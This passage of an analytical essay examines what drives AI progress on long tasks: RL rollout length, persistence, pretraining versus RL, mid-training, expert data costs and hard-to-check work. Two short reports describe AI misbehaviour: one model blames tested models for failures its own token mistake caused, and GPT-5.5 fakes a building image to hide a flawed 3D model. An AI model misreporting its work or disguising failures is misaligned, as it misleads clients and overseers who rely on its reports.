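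Giving up has the same effect in the formula as making a fatal mistake. If an agent makes a fatal mistake on 0.1% of steps and quits on another 0.9%, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. If it never quit, it would have the same chance on a task of about 693 steps, even though it made fatal mistakes just as often. A small change in behaviour could therefore make an agent look far more capable. That change may take little training, since RL can improve a model considerably by adjusting only 13 parameters.

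There is some evidence that the length of training tasks affects how persistent agents are. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared training lengths for small agents that work in a command-line terminal. Agents trained on short stretches gave up too early, and those trained on very long ones kept going after there was nothing useful left to do. Stretches of about 12,000 tokens gave a good balance. A token limit that is too tight can also teach an agent to stop trying. In *LexiHorizon* (2026), a search agent with 9 billion parameters trained stably when it had room for 128,000 tokens. With half as much, it kept running out of space, and eventually it searched less, wrote less and more often failed to give a valid answer.

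These results fit Goedecke's theory, but they also mean labs can't rely on short tasks alone. His Tower of Hanoi example also has another possible explanation. Sinha and colleagues think the models knew the method and followed it correctly for many steps before making a mistake, rather than refusing to write out the moves. Both may have happened in different attempts.

Gains from persistence also run out once an agent stops quitting. In the example above, removing all quitting made the horizon ten times as long, which is about a year's growth on METR's trend. Any further growth would have to come from making fewer mistakes or recovering from them better. Greater persistence could therefore explain a sudden jump in late 2025, but not a trend that has continued since.

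### What short tasks may leave out

Real mistakes are not independent, as self-conditioning shows, and many are not fatal, because agents can repair them. The formula leaves out recovery, which is as valuable as accuracy. An agent that makes mistakes on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of them in time can get about as far as one that makes mistakes on only 0.1%.

It is not obvious what counts as a step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. It also describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. Most of the 98 actions could have gone differently without doing harm.

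The formula also fits badly with GPT-5's results on METR's tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. On about two-thirds of them, GPT-5 either passed all six attempts or failed all six. With a constant error rate, its chance of passing all six attempts at such a task would have been at most about 7%, and its chance of failing all six at most about 5%. Its failures seem to have come less from occasional slips than from particular things it could not do, which a model can learn from short tasks only if those tasks include them.

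*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* gives a condition under which training on nearby goals carries over to distant ones. The agent must take the same actions to reach the next waypoint whether that waypoint is its final goal or a step towards a distant one. Much of the work on the online shop is like this, since adding a field to a database is the same job in the basket feature as in the checkout. Choosing how the database should store orders is different, because a design that works for today's task may make refunds impossible next week, and a model trained only on short tasks gets no feedback from that later problem.

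A lab could still teach part of this with short tasks. It could start the agent in the middle of a project that already has a bad design, and reward it for noticing and repairing the design. That would not teach the agent to avoid the bad design in the first place, or to recognize its own plan as the problem after hours of building on it. The lab probably needs some full-length rollouts to teach those skills.

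Training on even a few long tasks takes a lot of compute. If one long rollout uses as many tokens as fifty short ones, a lab that adds one long rollout for every fifty short ones doubles its token use. The leading labs don't publish their mix of long and short tasks, so outsiders can't tell how much compute they use on long ones.

Patel suspects that useful short tasks will eventually run out. In a few years, he suggests, models may have learned everything that artificial short tasks can teach, and further progress may have to come from learning on the job. Cursor already trains on its customers' interactions, but says most of these are still short and customers react within an hour. As agents take on longer jobs, the company expects less frequent but clearer feedback, because customers will be judging finished work.

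## Stronger models before reinforcement learning begins

Some of the skill a model needs for long tasks comes from the training it gets before RL begins. A better pretrained model sometimes passes tasks that its predecessor always failed, and during RL it learns from those first passes.

### What a higher pass rate is worth

If a better starting model raises the pass rate from 0.1% to 50%, the maximum information from a pass-or-fail grade rises from 0.011 bits to 1 bit. Assuming compute grows in proportion to rollout length, rollouts can then become 88 times as long before the maximum bits per FLOP falls below its original level.

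| Pass rate | Chance of at least one pass in 64 attempts | Most one grade can convey | Rollout length for the same bits per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.011 bits | 1 |
| 1% | 47% | 0.08 bits | 7 times as long |
| 10% | 99.9% | 0.47 bits | 41 times as long |
| 50% | nearly 100% | 1 bit | 88 times as long |

Small improvements in the starting model matter a lot on long tasks because mistakes compound. Suppose rebuilding the shop's checkout takes 500 steps and the model makes a fatal mistake on 1.4% of them. It would pass about 0.1% of the time. With half as many fatal mistakes, it would pass about 3% of the time, and each grade could convey more than 15 times as much information. With a tenth as many, it would pass about half the time.

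But those gains apply to a fixed task. If each new model starts at the same pass rate on tasks ten times as long, each graded rollout still takes ten times the compute. Better starting models keep pass rates from collapsing as tasks get longer, and a collapse would have made the slowdown much worse. To offset the longer rollouts as well, better models would have to need fewer rollouts. There is some evidence that they do. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a larger model needed only a sixth of a smaller model's RL compute to overtake it.

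### Why a few bits may be enough

In July 2026, Millidge proposed a reason why a strong model might need few rollouts. Reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and large gains can appear after only ten. Such fast gains are hard to explain if learning depends on the amount of information the model receives.

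Millidge's argument starts from the idea that some bits are more useful than others, a point also made by Ord and by Morris and colleagues. A grade in reinforcement learning concerns only the goal, while most of the bits in pretraining concern details that are noise to someone who only wants working programs, such as whether a programmer called a variable "cart" or "basket".

This noise limits how finely pretraining can tune a model. Millidge pictures training as a descent through valleys that contain narrower valleys. Noisy updates keep the model from settling into the narrower ones. RL gives a clearer signal about one kind of task, so the model drops quickly into the valley for that task. Similarly, when developers reduce the size of the updates late in pretraining, the model suddenly improves, then levels off again.

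RL therefore works well only when the model can already almost do the task. Grades contain far too little information to teach a language from scratch. Older RL systems that learned Atari games from nothing needed enormous amounts of play, whereas a language model has already learned most of what a software task requires before RL begins.

Millidge calls all this speculative, and the evidence is mixed. One piece of evidence is that policy gradients outperform repeated training on a model's own successes, which Millidge attributes to RL's more precise objective. But policy gradients may do better because they also learn from failures, and their advantage is not always clear. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites work in which training on filtered successes was competitive with them.

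The argument fits better with experiments on how much of a model RL has to change. Thinking Machines tested LoRA, a method that freezes a model and trains a small set of added parameters. The smallest version added about 3 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and in RL on mathematics it matched training the whole model. The run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the grades contained at most 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of added parameters. When Thinking Machines trained with LoRA on imitating worked examples instead, the smaller versions ran out of capacity and learned more slowly.

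They chose Llama because recent Qwen models were pretrained on data that improves their mathematics, so the worry about Morris and colleagues' 13 numbers applies less here. The result is still weak evidence of how close the model was to success before RL. Millidge acknowledges that a small change in a large model's parameters can greatly change its behaviour.

### Mid-training

Labs can also prepare the model before RL starts through mid-training, which is further next-token training on data chosen to resemble the tasks that RL will use. The web has plenty of finished programs but few records of someone working on one for hours, running it, reading the errors and undoing a bad change. Mid-training supplies such records and gives the model a target at every token. According to Millidge, it is meant to raise the pass rate until RL has some successes to learn from, and to reduce how much the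 model still has to learn during RL.

Mid-training takes a lot of data. SemiAnalysis reports that Meta used a trillion tokens of mid-training for a recent coding model, and expects that OpenAI uses five to ten times as many. For a model with 100 billion parameters, training on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. With sparse attention, the same compute would be enough for about 1.5 million attempts at the basket feature. The model would learn from 1.5 million grades, compared with a trillion token predictions in mid-training.

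Some of this data comes from RL. Labs keep the rollouts from earlier models and use them in mid-training for later ones. Meta did this for its coding model and found that the benefits of mid-training lasted through later stages. OpenAI also collects data from its separate RL projects for use in mid-training, according to SemiAnalysis.

A long rollout takes a lot of chip time to generate, but a lab can use it to train more than one model. The next model can train on a successful attempt at the basket feature as ordinary text, in a fraction of the chip time it took to produce, and may then start RL with a reasonable chance of rebuilding the checkout. If labs do this with every generation, RL on current tasks raises later models' starting pass rates on longer tasks. Improvements in the starting model are then partly the result of earlier RL.

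### Whether RL adds abilities

If RL can only bring out abilities that a model already has, then progress on long tasks ultimately depends on the training that comes before RL. Researchers often test whether RL is limited in this way with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), if RL raises pass@1 but the original model catches up when both get hundreds of attempts, RL has mostly made existing solutions more frequent. If the trained model still solves problems that the original cannot, RL has expanded the range of problems the model can solve.

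Many results fit the first pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school maths problems that a small Qwen model, always choosing its most likely token, got wrong before RL and right afterwards. With random sampling, the original model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts. It was right on 23.5% of individual attempts, so RL had plenty of successes to reinforce.

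Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find where in an answer the improvement from RL comes from. They tested a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 120 AIME problems, and RL raised its score from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model write the answers, but used the RL-trained model's choice whenever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and raised the score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL.

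A surprising amount of the gain came from the first word. The RL-trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and making the original model start that way raised its score to 13.2%. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) likewise found that fixing the first two tokens can bring a pretrained model close to its RL-trained counterpart. The opening word probably leads the model to continue in a style of careful reasoning that it learned in pretraining, since a single word can hardly teach it any mathematics.

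The other choices were harder to replace. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening and inserted the original model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, the score reached only 14.7%. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the gain either. In an answer averaging 6,200 tokens, 4% is about 250 tokens, each of which affects everything after it. RL had taught the model to make a few hundred good choices per answer, which could be a substantial skill even though it changes little of the text.

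RL needs some successes to start from, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof of this for a broad family of methods. When a task is too hard for the model to ever succeed, training can start with easier tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can improve a model on sub-tasks it already sometimes solves until it can combine them into solutions that the original model did not produce. Longer training may also help. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, short training mainly taught the model to format its answers, but 2,000 more updates after progress seemed to have stopped raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even with lenient marking of the format.

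On long tasks, it is hard to distinguish adding an ability from bringing out one the model already has. Suppose a model gets each of 500 steps right 90% of the time. It can do every step, but its chance of doing all 500 is about one in 10^23, so no realistic number of attempts would produce a success. If RL on shorter tasks raises its reliability to 99.9% per step, it will finish 61% of the time. RL has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but the model can now complete a task that it never would have completed before.

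That helps explain why small mathematics experiments can find so little new ability while agents keep taking on longer work. The starting model still matters, because it must already be capable of the individual steps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, suggests that apparently conflicting results often come from differences in how well the starting model already suits the task. If a model never gets a design decision right, even on a short task, it won't start to just because RL has made the other steps more reliable.

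### The case for pretraining as the main driver

A blogger who answered Patel's contest question thinks that improvements to pretraining have contributed far more to recent progress than any amount of RL. In this view, pretraining limits what a model can do, and RL helps the model reach that limit. The blogger points out that RL follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows, while pretraining follows a power law, which doesn't level off in the same way. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the pretraining curves measure errors in predicting tokens, while the RL curves measure pass rates, which would level off however the model had learned.

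The blogger's main evidence is that the big jumps came with new pretrained models: Claude 3.7, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.2, but not GPT-5 or GPT-5.1. Public information supports only part of this list.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best example. SemiAnalysis thinks Google's post-training compute for it was probably under 5% of pretraining compute at launch, but the model set a record on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, beating Gemini 2.0 Pro, released less than two months earlier, by 9 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a more doubtful example because, as Epoch AI notes, people disagree about whether it is just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The blogger gives no source for Opus 4.5.

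GPT-5.2 probably used a new pretrained model, though reports appear to conflict. Shortly before GPT-5.2 came out, Palazzolo's *OpenAI Developing ‘Garlic’ Model to Counter Google’s Recent Gains* reported on a new model codenamed Garlic. In *OpenAI Fast-Tracks New ‘Garlic’ AI Model*, eWeek expected it to become either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, and said it included fixes for bugs in an earlier model's pretraining. When GPT-5.2 launched, OpenAI's Aidan Clark told Fortune (2025) that the company had improved the model across the board, including in pretraining, but he would not say exactly which methods it had used.

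Yet The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* gives that distinction to GPT-5.5, released four months later. In *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) call GPT-5.5 OpenAI's first scale-up of pretraining since GPT-4.5 and add that Garlic "doesn't count". This suggests a way to reconcile the two claims. Most likely, GPT-5.2 had a new pretrained model that was no larger in scale, and GPT-5.5 had a bigger one.

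Epoch AI publishes index scores for these models, so it is possible to compare the gains with and without new pretraining:

| Releases | New pretrained model? | Gain on the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 (15 months) | No, according to SemiAnalysis | 21.2 points |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 (1 month) | Probably | 3.7 points |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 (3 months) | None reported | 3.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 (7 weeks) | Yes, and larger | 2.2 points |

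The first row is the strongest evidence against the blogger, and GPT-4.5 is further evidence. With GPT-4.5, OpenAI tried to improve mainly through larger pretraining, but the model scored 5 points lower than o1, which had come out two months earlier and, according to SemiAnalysis, used the older GPT-4o.

The last three rows are less informative. Each score is uncertain by about 2 points either way, and the time between two releases is not the time it took to develop the second. OpenAI may also choose how much RL to apply before each release. Some people who follow the company suspect that it releases each new pretrained model with just enough RL to beat its predecessor, then adds more RL for later versions. This would spread the benefit of a better pretrained model over several releases, so the gains would look smooth whatever their cause. GPT-5.5 also had plenty of RL. OpenAI and Nvidia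 advertised its training on a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and according to Kan and colleagues, that training consisted only of RL.

So the blogger's claim looks wrong for OpenAI from 2024 to mid-2025 and plausible for Google in early 2025. For 2026, nobody outside the labs can confidently say how much of the progress came from stronger starting models and how much from RL, particularly if mid-training includes rollouts from earlier RL.

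### What models can do without written reasoning

Researchers can also separate the two by making a model answer immediately, without written reasoning, and measuring its time horizon. This way, the model can rely only on the calculations it does while producing the answer.

In a note to its reply to Ord, Epoch AI says that this kind of ability seems to be growing exponentially and that RL does not seem to be the cause. The obvious alternative explanation is better or larger pretrained models, which would mean that starting models kept improving while RL got most of the attention. A model that can do more without writing out its reasoning also needs fewer tokens for the same work, though Epoch AI cautions that such a model may have to be larger, and each token would then take more compute.

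The best score on the capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. If better starting models continued to add 6 points a year, and the gains from RL and longer thinking simply added to that, better starting models would account for roughly two fifths of recent progress and RL and longer thinking for the rest.

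This split is crude because models without reasoning have also had post-training, and because a better starting model makes RL more effective, so the two effects do not simply add up. The series of record-setting models without reasoning also ends in February 2025 with GPT-4.5, which scored 137.6 points. GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI offers for quick replies, scored 143.6 in May 2026. That is a gain of about 5 points a year, close to the old pace, but Instant may be a smaller model than the regular GPT-5.5 and may do some reasoning.

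DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow a cleaner comparison because DeepSeek trained both from the same pretrained model and released them less than a month apart. R1 scored 6.6 points higher. RL and longer thinking together therefore raised the score about as much as a year of progress in models without reasoning, though this comparison cannot separate their effects.

### If pretraining stalled

Suppose a model starts RL with a 20% pass rate on tasks of a certain length. With the same reliability per step, it would pass 4% of tasks twice as long and 0.16% of tasks four times as long. On METR's trend, task length doubles twice in about seven months. If a lab kept using the same starting model, its tasks would go from useful for training to nearly useless in well under a year, unless RL on the intermediate lengths improved the model fast enough.

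OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that RL can do this for a while. But RL was then growing from a very small share of training compute, and most of the room for that growth is now gone. OpenAI could also keep updating the old model with mid-training, and SemiAnalysis takes a later knowledge cutoff in an OpenAI model as a sign that this has happened. If pretraining and mid-training both stopped improving today, progress on long tasks should slow more than it did in 2025.

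A stall does not look imminent. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the earlier pause in larger pretraining runs to a shortage of chips and to labs finding cheaper ways to improve their models. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000 in total. Epoch AI also estimates that reasoning training let labs reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, so it made sense to spend on reasoning training first. As RL gets more expensive, larger pretraining runs become attractive again, and GPT-5.5 suggests that OpenAI has already returned to them.

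If pretraining stalled, labs would probably notice first, because new models would start RL with lower pass rates on the next set of longer tasks. Outsiders would have to look at tests that models take without written reasoning, where growth should slow before it does in METR's time horizons.

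## Where slow or unclear feedback may still hold AI back

Most of the evidence for fast AI progress comes from work that a program can check. Unit tests can grade 64 attempts at the basket feature in minutes, and a lab can train on the results straight away. If quick, automatic checking explains the fast progress, models should improve more slowly at work whose results come late or depend on judgement. Rebuilding the online shop's checkout is an example, because the shop needs weeks to find out whether the new checkout sells more, and good engineers may disagree about whether its design will be easy to extend.

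The usual measures could fail to show a slowdown in work with slow or unclear feedback. Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found an acceleration mainly cover programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has become 1.9 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index behind this estimate covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

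### Depth without breadth

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord guesses that RL succeeds with so little information because it teaches narrow skills deeply but adds little breadth. DeepMind's Atari agents became far better than people at single games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Its Go program was superhuman at Go but could not have played noughts and crosses.

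Pretraining was much broader than RL. For every subject the developers had in mind, the text covered thousands of others, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics, so a higher score on one benchmark usually came with improvements elsewhere. People kept finding abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4 that OpenAI had not known about. Ord expects fewer such surprises as RL takes over, and thinks progress on the benchmarks that labs target will be weaker evidence of broad improvement than it used to be.

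Outsiders can't easily test whether skills learned through RL carry over to other kinds of work. If a new model is better at spreadsheets, the skill may have carried over from coding, or the lab may have bought spreadsheet tasks to train it on. Labs can make up for RL's narrowness by training on more kinds of work. Models would then improve almost everywhere even if Ord were right, but the labs would have to pay for each skill separately.

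### Tests that people grade

Epoch AI tried to automate its own work by giving six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that it could safely hand the task over. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

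The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own mistake had caused them.

A second round in November included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they are roughly level on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. This mismatch fits Ord's suspicion that benchmarks have become a poorer guide to other work.

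The most detailed test of open-ended work is a pair of case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and separate credit for chips. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's result on the six-point scale used by AI conferences, and both results were rejected.

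The agents did all the engineering themselves, debugging rented machines, running hundreds of experiments and writing complete papers. But their grades were only 2 and 1 out of 6. They had started with sensible ideas, much like those of the human researchers, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their credit unspent.

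Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for forecasts beforehand. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical failures expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but this did not happen. The median forecast gave the agents a 30% chance of producing a paper worth at least a weak acceptance. The agents did better than expected on the engineering, where they could see at once whether something worked, but fell short on the research itself.

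Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. In a repeat of one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways, so the result probably doesn't depend on one model or its software. But both models are now several months old.

The agents' own reviewing was much better than their research. They repeatedly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human experts later found most serious, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. If models can recognize poor research more reliably than they can produce good research, a lab could use their reviews as rewards in RL. However, Kirgis and colleagues point out that because both papers were bad, they cannot tell whether the AI reviewers could tell good papers from bad ones or would have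 rejected anything.

### How much an opinion can teach

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgement directly. They showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better, using experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the key 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Almost all the other models scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

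The researchers often disagreed too. Before they discussed the proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time. A simple model shows what that does to a training signal. If two researchers judge independently and each is right with probability q, then

chance that they agree = q² + (1 − q)²

because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Solving for q gives the reliability of a single opinion, and the formula for a pass-or-fail grade then gives the most that one opinion could convey about which proposal is better:

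| Which opinions count | Agreement | Reliability of one opinion | Most it could convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% | 0.04 bits |
| Only confident ones, after discussion | 68% | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| Confident ones with a clear difference in score | 77% | 87% | 0.43 bits |

A unit test that a model passes half the time can convey a full bit of information, about 23 times as much as a researcher's opinion given before discussion. Discussion made the opinions more useful but took much more of the researchers' time. For each research question, four researchers rated the proposals alone, argued about them in pairs and then revised their scores. A lab that wanted clear feedback on research judgement would have to pay for similar work on thousands of questions.

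### Low scores and slow improvement

Most of these tests measure how good models are at hard-to-check work and give little evidence of how fast they are improving. A model can be poor at such work and still be improving at it as quickly as it is at code. There is a hidden slowdown only if models are improving more slowly at hard-to-check work than at code.

The Remote Labor Index gives some of the best evidence on the rate of progress. It contains 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, graphic design, video and audio. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's work and decide whether a paying client would accept it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index started, and Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1% eight months later.

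These scores are low but rose quickly. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) went up about 7.5-fold. In METR's formula, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds on a given task by e^β. With β at 0.5, as in the earlier example, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would raise the odds about threefold in eight months. Progress on freelance work therefore seems to have been at least as fast as progress on METR's mostly software tasks.

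The starting score was only six projects, so luck could have affected it a lot. But even if the true starting rate was 5%, the odds rose 3.6-fold. Better tools may also have contributed to the rise, since the evaluators let agents operate graphical programs directly, which some of the earliest agents may not have been able to do.

The other results are mixed. The best score in Epoch AI's own test rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, though the tasks in the two rounds may not have been comparable. OpenAI's newest model scored no higher than its predecessor. Epoch AI removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Removing tasks that have become easy is sensible, but it means the scores will understate how much models have improved.

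According to Newsroom America, in the judgement tasks of METR's November update, staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues also find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks. This suggests that progress on such tasks has not stopped completely, though it could still be slower than progress on code.

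The strongest evidence for slow improvement comes from Baig and colleagues. Like older models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than chance at choosing between proposals, although they were at the frontier on general tests for agents. But the test had only 92 pairs, so each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Since human researchers reached only 77%, a model could have gone a third of the way from guessing to human level without the test reliably showing it.

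OpenAI's internal figures don't show agents doing consistently better on work that is easier to check. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. Code for running and serving models is among the easiest work to check, yet it had one of the lowest success rates, at 25%. Task length may explain some of the difference, if communication tasks tend to be short. People may also accept a mediocre summary more readily than a program that crashes.

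Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, but part of that gap may be constant. METR times people with general skills, and Naam notes that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. A ten-hour task on METR's scale might then take an OpenAI researcher an hour. That would make AI's time horizon in real work look ten times shorter without changing how fast it doubles.

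Clear feedback may matter more than fast feedback. In the strategy game Slay the Spire, a player makes a long series of choices before winning or losing, but the result is clear. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. However, a computer can play through a game quickly, while nothing can shorten the weeks it takes to learn whether customers like a checkout.

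These studies are good evidence that models are worse at judgement than at code, but only weak evidence that their judgement is improving more slowly. Even if it is, slow or unclear feedback may not be the reason. Labs may have spent less on training models for other work because code has a large market.

### Paying experts instead of buying chips

Longer and broader training could also raise costs that FLOP counts don't include. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that AI has improved mainly because labs added more and better data, with little clear progress in how much models learn from each example. Every new skill needs at least hundreds of experts to write example solutions and rubrics and explain their reasoning. He points to job advertisements for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings.

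People need far less practice than AI models do. By Patel's estimate, someone who takes in about 2,000 words an hour will have seen around 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. An educated person also doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

Larger models learn more from each example, but Patel doubts that size alone can close the gap. In a standard scaling law for pretraining, a model's error is

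error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants. An infinitely large model would have no middle term, so it could tolerate a larger last term and get by with less data. With the exponents from the Chinchilla study of 2022, which are about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, a model that had divided its compute optimally would still need about an eighth as much data to reach the same error. Patel puts the saving at about tenfold, far short of the thousands to millions by which he thinks people outdo models. The formula describes pretraining, though, and RL may behave differently.

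No precise public figures exist for what labs spend on experts and training environments. Patel writes that the companies supplying them earn billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions, but he gives no source. Beren Millidge also mentions billions spent on paying PhDs, doctors and other experts. A rough calculation suggests this is at least plausible. If a skill needs 300 experts for 100 hours each at $100 an hour, it costs $3 million, and a thousand such skills cost $3 billion.

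Worked examples from experts could get more expensive as tasks get longer, just as rollouts do. At $100 an hour, an example costs $100 for a one-hour task and $2,700 for a 27-hour task. If labs had needed as many examples in November 2026 as in March 2025, each as long as the models' full time horizon, their total cost would have risen 27-fold. Even then, longer tasks would not have slowed progress as long as the labs could pay and enough experts were willing to do the work.

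Patel also gives the main reason the cost may not matter. A person who had to read every public program before becoming a competent developer would never earn back the cost of training, but a lab pays for a skill once and can then use it in billions of sessions. A $3 million skill that customers use ten million times costs 30 cents per use. Rivals can also copy much of the skill through distillation, which Patel thinks is why open models are only a few months behind.

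Labs can save expert time by generating tasks automatically, as Cursor did by deleting features from programs. This method works for software, where tests already exist, but it can't produce tasks such as preparing a securities filing. Agents also can't yet reliably build environments for training and evaluating models. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 29% of attempts, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

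Others argue that labs need only train an AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn as efficiently as people. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve that problem. He adds that labs wouldn't teach models to make PowerPoint slides if they expected to have such a researcher soon. But slides bring in customers, and a lab that believed in automated research would still want revenue to fund it.

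### Learning on the job

Patel describes a dinner where a biologist said her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this misses what makes people useful. Another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and every job involves many small tasks like this that change from day to day. Building a training environment for each of them would never be worthwhile, whereas a new employee can learn them from a few corrections.

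Models could perhaps learn such things from the work they do for customers, though at present they usually learn nothing from it. Labs run models in a similar way during RL, where the models learn but do no useful work. In *More open questions*, Patel imagines a company hiring an AI for a month's trial and then sending the AI's developer a report card. The customer would supply the task, the environment and the grade, and would also pay for the rollout.

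The argument that longer tasks slow progress seems strongest when an agent gets only one grade a month. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." But many copies can work at once. A million agents on month-long jobs would receive a million grades a month, and at that rate it would take a little over five months to collect as many grades as DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. Written feedback could also convey much more than one bit.

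Other problems are harder to solve by adding copies. A customer wants the job done once, which rules out GRPO because it compares several attempts at the same task. The lab would need a method that learns from single attempts. Customers also reward what they notice. On one architecture project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, though the 3D model it had built was flawed. A client who never opened the model might have been pleased with the work. AI judges do no better, and overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold.

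Firms won't hire an agent that can't yet do the job, so developers would still have to train models to a useful level in purpose-built environments. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow from 27 hours to a working month of about 170 hours in a little under ten months. That forecast applies to well-specified software tasks, and firms may have to wait longer for an agent that can do a month of a management consultant's work.

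Patel also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth would rarely learn anything the others hadn't. In December 2025, he thought that within a year labs would release something they called continual learning, but that matching how people learn on the job might take another five to ten years.

When results come late, however, deployed work has an advantage that built environments can hardly match. An agent that keeps working on the online shop for a year will have to deal with the refunds that its own database design made impossible. The lab can learn from this only if the shop shares its records and the lab can trace the problem to a decision made months earlier, probably by an older model.
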